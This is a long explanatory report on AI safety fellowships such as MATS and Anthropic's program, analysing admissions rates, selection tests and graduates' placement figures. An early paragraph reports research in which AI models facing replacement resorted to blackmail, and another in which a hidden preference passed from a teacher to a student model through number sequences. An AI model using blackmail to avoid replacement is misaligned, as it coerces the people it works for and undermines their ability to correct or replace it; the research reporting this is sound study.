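# How quickly graduates of AI safety training programs find paid alignment research work

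## What are these programs, and what counts as a paid research role?

Technical alignment research uses experiments and mathematics to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and governance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives newcomers projects in areas such as scalable oversight (keeping a model honest and helpful on tasks where it outperforms the people checking it), AI control (keeping a system harmless in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network works internally).

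Two past projects illustrate the research fellows do. One group of Anthropic's fellows placed 16 models in simulated companies, gave them access to email and sensitive information, and had them face replacement or a conflict of goals. Models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail. Another group had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate plain number sequences, then trained a "student" model on them. The student also developed the preference, but only when both models started from the same base model.

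Paid alignment researchers mostly work for AI companies, nonprofits, governments or universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run safety teams. The nonprofits include Redwood Research; METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own; and the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley. The government employers include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities hire faculty, postdoctoral researchers and research staff. Constellation says graduates of its Astra Fellowship, a training program in Berkeley, have gone to all three companies, Redwood Research, METR and both government bodies.

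Research scientists usually train by doing a PhD, which takes roughly four to six years. The argument for shorter training comes mostly from the people who run the short programs. MATS, an educational nonprofit that has supported new researchers since late 2021, regards AI risk as urgent and the field as short of talent, which is a reason not to wait five years for new researchers. It also wants people it thinks the traditional routes miss, such as mathematicians, physicists and security specialists with no record in machine learning. Access to mentors may be a further reason. Many of the supervisors on the mentor lists work at companies and nonprofits, which do not award doctorates, so students who want to learn from them need a route other than a PhD.

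At least one organizer treats doctoral study and AI safety training programs as interchangeable. AI Safety Camp, which runs online team projects, lets people lead a research project if they are a year into a PhD or have completed a program such as MATS. This rule doesn't show what employers accept. The programs also don't simply replace a doctorate, since some participants already have one.

### From courses to company fellowships

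Skills courses are the least demanding programs for newcomers. Students mostly work through existing material, whereas participants in all the programs that follow attempt a project of their own. BlueDot Impact teaches introductory AI safety online, and ARENA teaches the machine learning engineering needed for alignment experiments.

Other programs offer part-time remote projects. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with an established researcher for three months. Projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR is a volunteer program, according to its 2025 *Mentor* listing, so participants need another income. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in Fall 2025, and the Spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects to undergraduates and working professionals. AI Safety Camp also runs online for three months, but its participants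 form teams around projects selected in advance.

A full-time mentorship program is a bigger step, because the fellow has to put a job or degree on hold and often move to another city. MATS and Astra are examples, as is LASR Labs in London, where fellows work in teams of three or four and each team writes and submits a paper. Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow* program, also in London, ran for nine weeks from February to April 2026. In the previous cohort, 70% of fellows who applied for an extension received funding for up to six more months.

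Company fellowships take much the same form, but an AI developer hosts the fellows and may later hire them. Anthropic's program began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot in April. Anthropic's fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's get no access to internal systems. Constellation provides workspace in Berkeley for both fellowships and handles Anthropic's applications.

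| Program | Cohort | Length | Pay to the fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | 3 months, part-time | None (on the 2025 terms) |
| LASR Labs | January 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total, plus food and flights |
| MATS | January 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Constellation (Astra) | January 2026 | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic | July 2026 onward | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US |
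| OpenAI | September 2026 | Almost 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement |

Constellation describes Astra as a five-month program, but its timetable for the January 2026 cohort has a core of about three months followed by an extension of about three more. Anthropic's stipend may have risen since the figure listed here. A job-board copy of Anthropic's listing for Economics & Policy fellows starting in January 2027 gives a stipend of $4,615 a week, but it is unclear whether safety fellows will get the same.

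Even at the lower figure, an Anthropic fellow earns about $16,700 a month, an annual rate of $200,000. Many salaried researchers at nonprofits and universities earn less, so pay is a poor guide to whether someone has a job.

### One fellow's way through MATS

MATS has the most published detail of these programs, and its terms have been changing quickly. It planned its Summer 2026 cohort for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest so far, and then moved to three cohorts a year. The twelve-week stipend rose from $15,000 in Summer 2026 to $19,200 for Winter 2027. Fellows also get a computing budget, which pays for experiments and is not income.

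Applicants to the Empirical track of MATS for Winter 2027 must submit a first form by September 6, 2026. It takes a few hours and includes two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. In September, MATS tests those who advance on research taste and coding, and the coding test takes three to five hours. Applicants who pass then rank "streams", each a research agenda with one or more mentors. MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors review the applications in October and early November, often with their own interviews and work tests. A matching process uses the rankings from both sides, and offers go out by mid-November. Few applicants get as far as the program's first day on January 19, four and a half months after the first deadline.

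Fellows work 40 hours a week on one project, including at least an hour meeting with their mentor. In the MATS stream run by Anthropic's researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows try some out for about a week, and fellows get their assignments in the second week. A research manager employed by MATS helps them plan and deal with obstacles. Fellows usually submit a research plan partway through and present their results at a symposium at the end, in this case by April 10, 2027.

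The extension begins about two weeks later, lasts 6 to 12 months, and pays $7,680 a month. MATS awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and presentation. It reports that about 75% of all fellows continue and that roughly 80% of those who apply succeed. In its Autumn 2026 announcement, MATS wrote that over 80% "of fellows" receive an extension, which confuses the two rates. If both rates describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply. The extension is therefore the normal next step, and MATS estimates that it makes up around 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

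Under the older terms in MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows had to find their own money partway through the program to cover housing, daily expenses and office space afterwards. Graduates who continued the same project with the same mentor therefore lived on grants, while those who do so today live on a MATS stipend. Any comparison between early and recent cohorts has to allow for this difference.

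Fellows can start looking for jobs during the main program, during the extension or after both, and research managers give career advice and help with applications. Sometimes the mentor's organization hires the fellow, who then hardly has to search. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and, according to a testimonial published by Constellation, joined METR's policy team immediately afterwards. Because Constellation chose which testimonials to publish, his shows that this quick route exists but not how common it is. A MATS fellow who takes the full twelve months is funded until late April 2028, more than nineteen months after the application deadline.

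### What can follow a program

A graduate's situation at any given date will usually fit one of these descriptions:

- A salaried job in alignment or other AI safety research.
- An internship, which usually pays but ends on a set date with no promise of a job.
- A funded extension of the program just finished.
- Independent research on a grant, with a funder supporting the researcher directly.
- A PhD, usually with a stipend of its own.
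- A further fellowship, for instance SPAR followed by MATS, or MATS followed by a company fellowship.
- Work outside safety, which includes going back to an old job and building AI products.
- No paid work, whether the graduate is job-hunting, researching unpaid or doing something else.

People move between these categories, sometimes within months, so a count taken in June can differ a good deal from one taken in December. Founders are hard to classify because someone who starts a safety organization may have no salary until funding arrives.

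The programs' headline categories are broader than the first line of the list. MATS reports the share of alumni "working in AI alignment, transparency, and security", a phrase that doesn't specify whether a PhD student or a fellow on an extension stipend counts. MATS also has tracks in policy, biosecurity and field-building, so a graduate could have a salaried safety job without doing technical research.

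### When the clock stops

The measured time to a paid role depends heavily on these definitions. A hypothetical graduate, Ines, starts MATS on January 19, 2027, and finishes the main program on April 10. Two weeks later she begins a twelve-month extension, which ends in late April 2028. On June 1, 2028, she starts a salaried job at a nonprofit.

How long Ines waited for a paid research role depends on what counts as one and when the count starts. If a stipend counts as pay for research, she had a paid role from the day she arrived, so her wait after the program was zero. If the main program counts as training but the extension counts as work, she waited two weeks. If only the salaried job counts, she waited almost fourteen months, or about five weeks if the count starts at the end of the extension. Even the five-week gap could be missed by a survey that asked whether she had a job lined up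 when her funding ended, since she could truthfully answer yes if she had accepted the offer in March 2028.

A newcomer planning a career needs to know whether an employer will want her on its staff, and a stipend shows only that somebody will pay for her training. There is still a fair argument for the generous count, since a fellow on an extension does full-time research under a mentor for a stipend of $92,160 a year. But the programs themselves draw a similar line between fellows and employees. Anthropic guarantees no fellow a full-time offer and does not sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many employees. MATS brings foreign fellows to the United States on J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors.

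From here on, a paid research position means a salaried job whose main work is alignment or other AI safety research. Research engineers, postdocs and people on fixed-term employment contracts count, and founders count from their first salary. Internships, fellowship stipends, extensions, grants and PhD funding do not count, and they appear separately where the data allow. The time to a first paid position runs from the end of the main program to the first day of the job, which for Ines is almost fourteen months. Figures from programs or surveys that measure something else keep the source's label.

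This strict definition will make some successful people look slow. Ines, for example, may have turned down two offers in the summer of 2027 to finish a paper with her mentor. A long wait can mean that the search failed, but it can equally mean that the extension was the better option.

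## How hard is it to get into a program?

In Summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage of its application process, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Its admissions page listed a rate of "about 4-7%" in late 2025. In Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, MATS accepted 33%.

MATS (2026) gives more detail. It is an unsigned set of 31 analyses covering five cohorts, dated May 10, 2026, and appears to be an internal document for the staff redesigning admissions. Its notes mention a "project memory", which suggests that an AI coding assistant did much of the work. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables. For instance, it puts about 600 people in the final stage, while the table has 804. The tables also sometimes contradict each other. One has 638 Empirical-track applicants in that stage and another has 791. The tables are still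 more reliable than the commentary, and their main totals fit MATS's public statements. For example, MATS planned for 120 fellows in Summer 2026, and the table has 126 offers.

### Acceptance rates and their denominators

The 7% and 4.3% acceptance rates for Summer 2025 are based on the same fellows but different applicant counts. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, and 7% of those is about 100 places. If 100 places is 4.3% of first-stage applicants, more than 2,300 people must have started, so roughly 900 didn't complete an application. For someone who intends to finish, 7% is the fairer figure if most of those 900 gave up, but 4.3% is closer to the truth if MATS screened many of them out.

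In Summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 7% or 4.3% rates, because completing an application in 2025 included applying to particular mentors. In 2026 only people who had passed two rounds of screening applied to mentors, so most of the 2,203 never did.

The rate has probably not fallen with every cohort, either. At least 117 people had offers for Winter 2026, according to the tables in MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, and that cohort had 1,296 completed applications. That is an offer rate of at least 9%, although some people presumably turned their offers down.

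| Program and round | Applicants counted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2022 | Open applications, stage not specified | 33% |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | Entered the first stage | 4.3% |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | Completed every stage | About 7% |
| MATS, Winter 2026 | Completed applications | At least 9% (offers) |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | All applications | 5.7% (offers) |
| Anthropic, LASR Labs, Astra, Pivotal, ERA, SPAR, ARENA | n/a | No published rate found |

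ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge. Acceptance rates for the other seven programs are hard to find, if they are published at all. A program's size doesn't show how selective it is, since the 309 people on SPAR projects in Fall 2025 could have been one in three applicants or one in thirty.

Entry requirements are also a poor guide to how hard it is to get in. Anthropic's fellowship asks for strong Python programming but not for a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Loose requirements let more people apply, which if anything lowers each applicant's chance of admission. MATS takes undergraduates as well as people with doctorates, but Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* calls some tangible research output, such as a paper, blog post or open-source project, "for practical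 purposes a requirement". Ryan Kidd of MATS has described "a highly elite set of programs and job market", which he blames on slow growth in the field. In his view, the field lacks strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers.

Applying to several programs helps, but they all look at the same record, so a weakness that leads one to reject an applicant will often lead others to do the same. Three applications with a 6% chance each would give someone a 17% chance of at least one place if the outcomes were independent. Because they aren't, the actual chance is lower.

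### How MATS chose its Summer 2026 fellows

MATS first reviewed applications centrally in Summer 2026. Before that, each mentor stream reviewed its own applicants, with some central review added for Winter 2026. The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the last column uses them to calculate the chance of an offer for an applicant who reached each stage.

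| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants | Share who went on to get an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 5.7% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% | 15.7% |
| Approached by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 66.7% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | n/a |

Stage 1 was a form about the applicant's background, experience, motivation and preferred tracks. A language model screened the forms and removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which was only about one in ten.

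Stage 2 made the largest cut, removing 1,187 people. Language models again scored applicants, this time against rubrics. On the Empirical track, half of an applicant's composite score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. Within technical execution, machine learning engineering counted for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%.

MATS also adjusted the research score for relevance. Research experience close to the applicant's chosen streams counted in full, adjacent experience counted for 85% and distant experience for 60%. For example, a physicist who scores 9 out of 10 for research skills, but whose work is distant from her chosen stream, would have her score cut to 5.4, which lowers her composite score by 1.8 points. She would need to score about five points higher on technical execution to make up the difference through that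 score alone. MATS wants physicists and mathematicians whom the usual routes miss, but this formula puts them at a serious disadvantage on its largest track unless they have already done some related research.

Applicants at stage 2 could also take a coding test and, for some streams, a two-part test of research taste. MATS also scored how they prioritized different risks from AI. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that none of these clearly improved on the composite score at predicting which applicants mentors would rank, though the first part of the research-taste test came closest.

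At stage 3, mentors made the decisions. The remaining 804 people applied to particular streams, and 519 of them got at least some response, such as an invitation to an interview or a work test. These tests can be long. Under the older process, the application for one mentor took about 12 hours of research. Streams then ranked the 189 people they wanted, which eliminated nearly two-thirds of those they had contacted. Of those ranked, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

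Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had chosen the Empirical track. The offer rate was 6.4% for applicants who chose Empirical, 5.2% for Theory, 3.8% for Policy & Strategy and 2.2% for Compute Infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, and someone who chose both Theory and Empirical counts toward both rates even if an empirical stream accepted them, so the true rate for theory places could be well below 5.2%.

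Applicants are also well qualified. Of those who completed applications for Winter 2026, 28% were at doctoral level and another 36% at master's level. The doctoral share for Summer 2026 is only 8%, but the education categories for that round add up to 75%, so the drop is probably due to missing data.

### What the tests predict

A selection test can predict who gets in without predicting who does well, and MATS has data on both for its coding test, made by the company CodeSignal, in three cohorts up to Winter 2026. The test predicted admission fairly well, which isn't surprising, since reviewers could see the scores. Its AUCs were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so it is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

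Mentors later rated the fellows they had supervised on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with MATS's mission. They did not give higher overall ratings to fellows with higher coding scores. The correlations between coding scores and overall ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Coding ability may still matter. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and those with weak coding scores had to get in on some other strength. A fellow with a poor score and an excellent paper may do as well as one with an excellent score and a poor paper, so the score predicts little among fellows even if it would have predicted a lot among all applicants. The samples, at 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, are also too small to rule out a weak positive relationship.

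The analysis nonetheless recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The Winter 2027 process still includes a coding test, though it may be a different one. Summer 2026 applicants had already taken a custom version.

Other parts of the application predict ratings only somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education, technical background and, where available, reviewers' scores. These explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. The commentary says the maximum was 25%, but two of the three figures are higher. The true values may well be lower, because a model with several predictors and about 60 people will always fit the data partly by chance, and in the first cohort random predictors would have explained about as much of the variation.

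The composite score introduced in Summer 2026 has no such check yet, because the analysis came out before mentors had rated that cohort. The score has an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which Empirical applicants mentors ranked, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. But much of that predictive power is circular, because a low score usually kept an applicant from reaching the mentors. Among applicants who did reach them, the AUC falls to 0.68.

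Mentors' ratings are an imperfect standard. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four ratings rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression and base all four ratings on it. Mentors have also usually chosen the people they rate. Participants' later research would be a better standard, but it takes years to appear.

A rejection at stage 3 is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's research ability. It may well mean that a few mentors had few places and wanted a different background. People who reapply do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them pass the early stages.

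### Whether fellows are getting stronger

Shortly before the Winter 2026 cohort, MATS's leadership claimed that measures of fellows' technical ability had consistently risen, citing mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. The ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* only partly support that claim.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
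|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7th | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8th (Summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9th (Winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The 9th cohort had no ratings when MATS's leadership made the claim. Ratings for the three cohorts before it rose and then fell back, so they don't show a consistent rise. Ratings may have improved between 2022 and the 6th cohort, but the table doesn't go back that far.

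The share of high ratings ranged from 22% to 40% across cohorts, though the commentary puts it at around 25–35% and calls the distributions "remarkably stable". The 9th cohort looks better than the others, but it is only one cohort, and its mentors may have been more generous. Even flat ratings wouldn't show that fellows' ability had stayed the same, because mentors probably expect more of fellows than they did a few years ago, and scores stay flat if expectations rise as fast as ability.

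A lower acceptance rate does not prove that fellows are better, because the rate would also fall if the program became famous and attracted thousands of unsuitable applicants.

### The dispute over what MATS selects for

Some people in the field think MATS has got worse at choosing fellows, even if the fellows may now be better engineers. They argue that as a program gains prestige, applicants learn what it measures and work on that. Coding and machine learning experience are easy to measure, and the richest employers want both. Strategic judgment, a sense of which problems matter and why, is harder to test and easily gets less weight. One critic claims that by the end of a recent cohort, half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

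MATS's leadership rejects that figure, and no survey backs it. A former fellow in both the 4th and 8th cohorts said that a few people in the 8th seemed never to have thought much about the danger, but most were very concerned. The fellow remembered more outstanding people in the 4th cohort, and also more very weak ones.

*MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisors select mentors and mentors select fellows. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for Summer 2022 but only 27% of mentor applicants for Winter 2026, and over that time its mentors have moved from theory toward experiments. Many of them now want fellows who can carry out a project, and expect strategic judgment to develop on the job. Supporters of this approach say that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, and that experiments on modern AI systems require more engineering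 than the early theoretical work did.

In one of their two main replies, the critics question whether the field has enough good ideas. More engineers will speed up its current projects, which helps if those projects are roughly the right ones. But if they mostly miss the hard problems, more engineers will produce more of the wrong research, and the field needs people who can tell which research addresses those problems.

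The other reply is that a mentor needs a project finished in three months, but MATS is also choosing people for careers that may last decades. Nobody can make graduates stay in safety work, and someone with little interest in AI's dangers may take a better-paid job making AI more capable. Defenders answer that people can do useful work out of curiosity or professional pride, such as building research tools. This is true, but the same motives could just as easily lead them into ordinary AI development. The critics seem right that motivation matters more in a program meant to start careers than it would in a three-month contract.

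One suggestion is to give applicants a closed-book test on why advanced AI might be dangerous, but they could memorize the answers, and a correct answer wouldn't show that they cared. MATS's leadership thinks the balance may shift anyway, because mentors will need fewer people to run experiments as AI takes over more of that work.

The admissions data partly support the critics. In all three cohorts with coding scores, fellows who scored higher tended to get lower ratings from their mentors for alignment with MATS's mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). The selection process alone could produce this pattern, even if good programmers care about AI safety as much as other applicants do. Strong coders may get in with ordinary motivation, while weaker ones need unusual commitment to make up for their scores. If so, MATS has been admitting some people mainly for their coding, which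 is close to what the critics say.

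## Where do MATS graduates end up?

The most detailed public account of MATS graduates' careers is a survey MATS ran in early to mid 2024. It went to alumni of the first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. The latest graduates had finished less than a year before the survey, and the earliest about two years before. A fifth of respondents had a PhD, and the rest were split evenly between master's and bachelor's degrees.

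| Current work | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Conducting alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Anything else | About 21% | About 15 |

MATS adds the first two rows together and reports that 78% of respondents were in one of these two kinds of work. The 78% includes 21 independent researchers who had no employer, so it isn't an employment rate. The survey results don't show how many of the 21 had any income from their research.

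Independent research can be a choice, but for some graduates it sounds more like waiting for a job. One respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quickest. Another had spent years applying for any AI safety position that fit their constraints, and found living on short-term grants too stressful. A third called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd mentions fellows feeling pushed to apply for highly competitive grants early in their careers, under the pressure of six-month grant timelines. Of all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would help them.

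The 49% includes interns and may include PhD students who regard their doctoral research as alignment work, so it isn't quite an employment rate either. Two of the sample answers MATS published came from doctoral students continuing research they had begun in the program. However, someone with a salaried job in AI governance research would probably have chosen a different answer. The interns and students likely outnumber the governance researchers, since these early cohorts were mostly technical, so the share of respondents with a paid research position was probably somewhat below half. MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension cohort has a similar gap, with 61% reported in full-time AI safety work but only 6% at technical safety organizations.

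### What respondents said about job hunting

In the MATS survey, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

The 64% covers only respondents who got past the first round and gave details, so it isn't the chance of getting a job. It excludes applicants who failed at the first round, and MATS doesn't separate them from people who never applied. At most 25 people, about 35% of all respondents, reported accepting an offer, and the number would be that high only if all 39 who got past the first round gave details.

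That is at least ten fewer than the 35 people working or interning on alignment. Some of the ten may have accepted offers without giving details. Others may have founded an organization, returned to a PhD, or joined their mentor's team without a formal search.

MATS first reported a capabilities figure of 7%, then removed two people who had not completed the program in the period the survey covered. It also left out two who answered only in September 2024, after it had compiled its other statistics. Counting those two would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd argues that this would be misleading because MATS also left out several other alumni who answered late. The share is small either way, but alumni who work on making AI more powerful may be less willing than others to tell MATS.

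### How much the silent alumni could change

If the 72 respondents were 46% of those surveyed, the survey went to about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not answer. The true share working or interning on alignment was then between about 22% (35 of 157), if none of those 85 were, and about 76% (120 of 157), if all of them were.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not answer | Working or interning on alignment | Including independent research |
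|---|---|---|
| None did this work | 22% | 36% |
| Half as likely to do it as respondents | 35% | 57% |
| As likely as respondents | 49% | 78% |
| All did this work | 76% | 90% |

The top and bottom rows are unrealistic, but they are the only limits that require no guesswork. The true share is probably below the third row, because people who have left a field have little reason to fill in a form about their progress in it, and people with good news usually like to report it. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a busy employee may ignore the form while an independent researcher hoping for help finding a job fills it in. The second row is a reasonable guess, and it implies that only about a third of early graduates were working or interning on alignment.

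### The 80% and 75% claims

Since 2025, MATS has advertised a single placement rate, with wording that varies from page to page.

| Source of the claim | Graduates counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for Winter 2026 | Those who graduated before 2025 | 80% |
| MATS, call for Summer 2026 | "Alumni", with no date limit | About 80% |
| MATS, call for Autumn 2026 | Those who graduated before 2025 | 80% |
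| MATS, home page in mid-2026 | "Alumni", with no date limit | 80% |
| MATS, admissions page after September 6, 2026 | Those who graduated before 2026 | 75% |

The 80% figure amounts to about 420 people if it covers all 527 MATS alumni as of spring 2026, but only about 220 if it covers the roughly 270 who graduated before 2025. Versions of the claim without a date limit probably also refer to the pre-2025 graduates, since the latest cohort had barely finished.

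None of these pages explains how MATS calculated its rate. The best clue is a comment on the 2024 survey, in which Kidd wrote that MATS was researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete but the information was usually public. If the headline rates come from that work, they avoid the survey's main weakness, because MATS could look up graduates who didn't respond, for example on LinkedIn.

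MATS has not published its rules for deciding which jobs count. Its home page lists academic groups such as Mila in Montreal and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley among the places alumni have gone, so PhD students may well count. The list also includes Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker rather than a research group. Someone whose profile says "independent AI safety researcher" could have a good grant or no income at all.

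One sign that most of the 80% did have employers is that MATS, in its call for Winter 2026, said the group included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and other organizations. About 270 people had graduated before 2025, and 80% of them is about 220, so nearly everyone MATS counted would have been at an organization of some kind. That is much better than the 2024 survey result, and many of the independent researchers may plausibly have found positions by then. However, the list of organizations ends with "and more", so it could include university groups and companies the graduates founded themselves.

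### Whether the fall is a trend

The 75% rate covers the same group as the 80% rate plus everyone who graduated in 2025, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that outcomes got worse.

MATS's numbers allow a rough estimate of the share of 2025 graduates in safety work. MATS counted 446 fellows when it called for Summer 2026 applications. The Summer 2025 cohort had 98 and the previous one at least 76, so about 174 people finished in 2025 and about 272 earlier. At 75%, about 335 of the 446 were in safety work. If the rate among earlier graduates was still 80%, they account for about 218 of those 335. That leaves about 117 of the 174 who finished in 2025, or 67%.

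The whole fall from 80% to 75% could come from a lower rate among the newest graduates, with no change among the older ones. A difference in how long they had to find work would not explain this well. The newest graduates covered had finished the main program about a year before MATS first published the 80% in autumn 2025, and the same was true of the 75% in autumn 2026. Recent graduates also made up roughly two-fifths of the total both times.

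The decline may be real, or it may come from rounding. If MATS rounds to the nearest five percentage points, the true rates could be 78% and 77%. A few fellows may still have been on stipends when MATS counted, because the extension, originally announced as six months for the Summer 2025 cohort, can now last twelve. Nobody outside MATS knows how it counts such fellows. Older graduates may also have left the field since 2025, in which case the newest ones did better than 67%.

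The fall is at most weak evidence that 2025 graduates have had a harder time finding work. MATS could show whether they have by publishing the share of each cohort in salaried safety work twelve months after the main program.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people from the first through eighth cohorts responded. The results are in the same set of analyses as the admissions data, with the same conflicts between tables and commentary. The analyses don't give a response rate, but if the survey went to all of the roughly 450 alumni, about 27% answered, down from 46% in 2024. Participation was voluntary, and according to the analysis, respondents skew heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. In its overview, MATS recommends treating the results as an upper bound.

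The table of outcomes covers only the 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onward. It splits most cohorts into two groups, apparently separating people who did only the main program from those who also did an extension, so each percentage is based on at most 20 people, and some on as few as four. In a group of four, one person changing jobs moves the rate by 25 percentage points. Combining the two groups in each split cohort gives slightly more reliable numbers.

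| Cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Received funding since MATS | "AI safety org" | "Frontier lab" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 10 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 5th | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 6th | 23 | 17 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| 7th | 30 | 22 | 9 | 28 | 22 |
| 8th | 33 | 12 | 7 | 32 | 31 |
| Total | 106 | 68 | 49 | 101 | 86 |

The last two columns, which are supposed to describe respondents' current employers, cannot be right. They show 95% of respondents at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier AI companies. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could belong in both columns, but four-fifths of respondents could not plausibly have worked for a handful of companies. The "frontier lab" column also includes all 18 respondents in the second half of the 8th cohort, even though most of them had probably just started an extension.

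The commentary reports that 50–80% or more of respondents work at AI safety nonprofits or companies, which is lower than the table's figures of at least 83% for every cohort. A coding error seems likely. The program may have counted any answer to a question about employers as a yes, or counted employers people hoped to join as their current ones. Either way, these columns are not evidence of where MATS graduates work.

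The funding column is more believable. Of the 20 respondents from the 4th and 5th cohorts, 18 had received funding since MATS, compared with 7 of the 33 from the 8th. This fits what is known about the program's terms, because the older graduates had more time to win grants and needed them more before MATS paid extension stipends. The table treats a missing answer as no funding, so the true numbers may be higher.

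The 2025 survey therefore adds very little about employment for someone deciding whether to apply. The 2024 survey is older and covers a much smaller program, but its categories make sense.

### Whether they would have got there anyway

Even a perfect placement rate wouldn't show how much of it was due to MATS. The program selects people who have already done some research and want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have had a good chance of finding such work without it. The program's counterfactual effect is the difference between graduates' actual outcomes and the outcomes they would have had without MATS, and only the actual outcomes can be observed.

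MATS has mostly tried to find out whether the program helped by asking its graduates. In the 2024 survey, it put the question to alumni who had advanced in job applications. Of these, 49% said the program had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could easily recognize, and 8% said it had contributed nothing.

Respondents to the 2025 survey could name several ways in which MATS had helped them:

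| Way in which MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first on this list, although according to the MATS commentary, connections and résumés dominate it and skills come up less often. That reading is more reasonable if the résumé, connections and reference rows count as one category, because together they have 75 mentions, but some of those mentions come from the same people. The distinction matters to newcomers because, if the benefit is mostly skill, they could get part of it by studying alone or working as an engineer, while a mentor's reference is much harder to get outside a program.

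In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers. 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is separate from the 78% about current work, and it combines two quite different answers, since "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". Smaller groups said MATS sped up their publication, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six months.

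Founders make some of the strongest claims about MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says on the program's home page that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS, because it let the founders get to know each other's work. His statement is more convincing than most such testimonials because he explains how MATS helped, but MATS chose which testimonials to put on that page.

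Some graduates felt that MATS had not helped them. One respondent to the 2024 survey thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job. Another came away feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether it was better to know this.

All of these answers are flawed because people don't know what would have happened to them without MATS. A graduate who got a job through a MATS contact can't know whether she would have found another three months later through someone else. She may also give the program too much credit because she is grateful for the mentorship, housing and stipend. Other graduates may give it too little, since successful people often underestimate how much help they had.

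Asking fellows about their immediate plans avoids some of this, because they have less to imagine. For the Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that 24% might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one. Another 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% might have taken classes. Fellows could choose more than one answer, so at most 37% named independent alignment research. This suggests MATS brought a good number of people into full-time alignment research sooner than they would have managed alone. But the answers cover only one winter, and someone who would have spent it taking classes might have had a safety job by the next.

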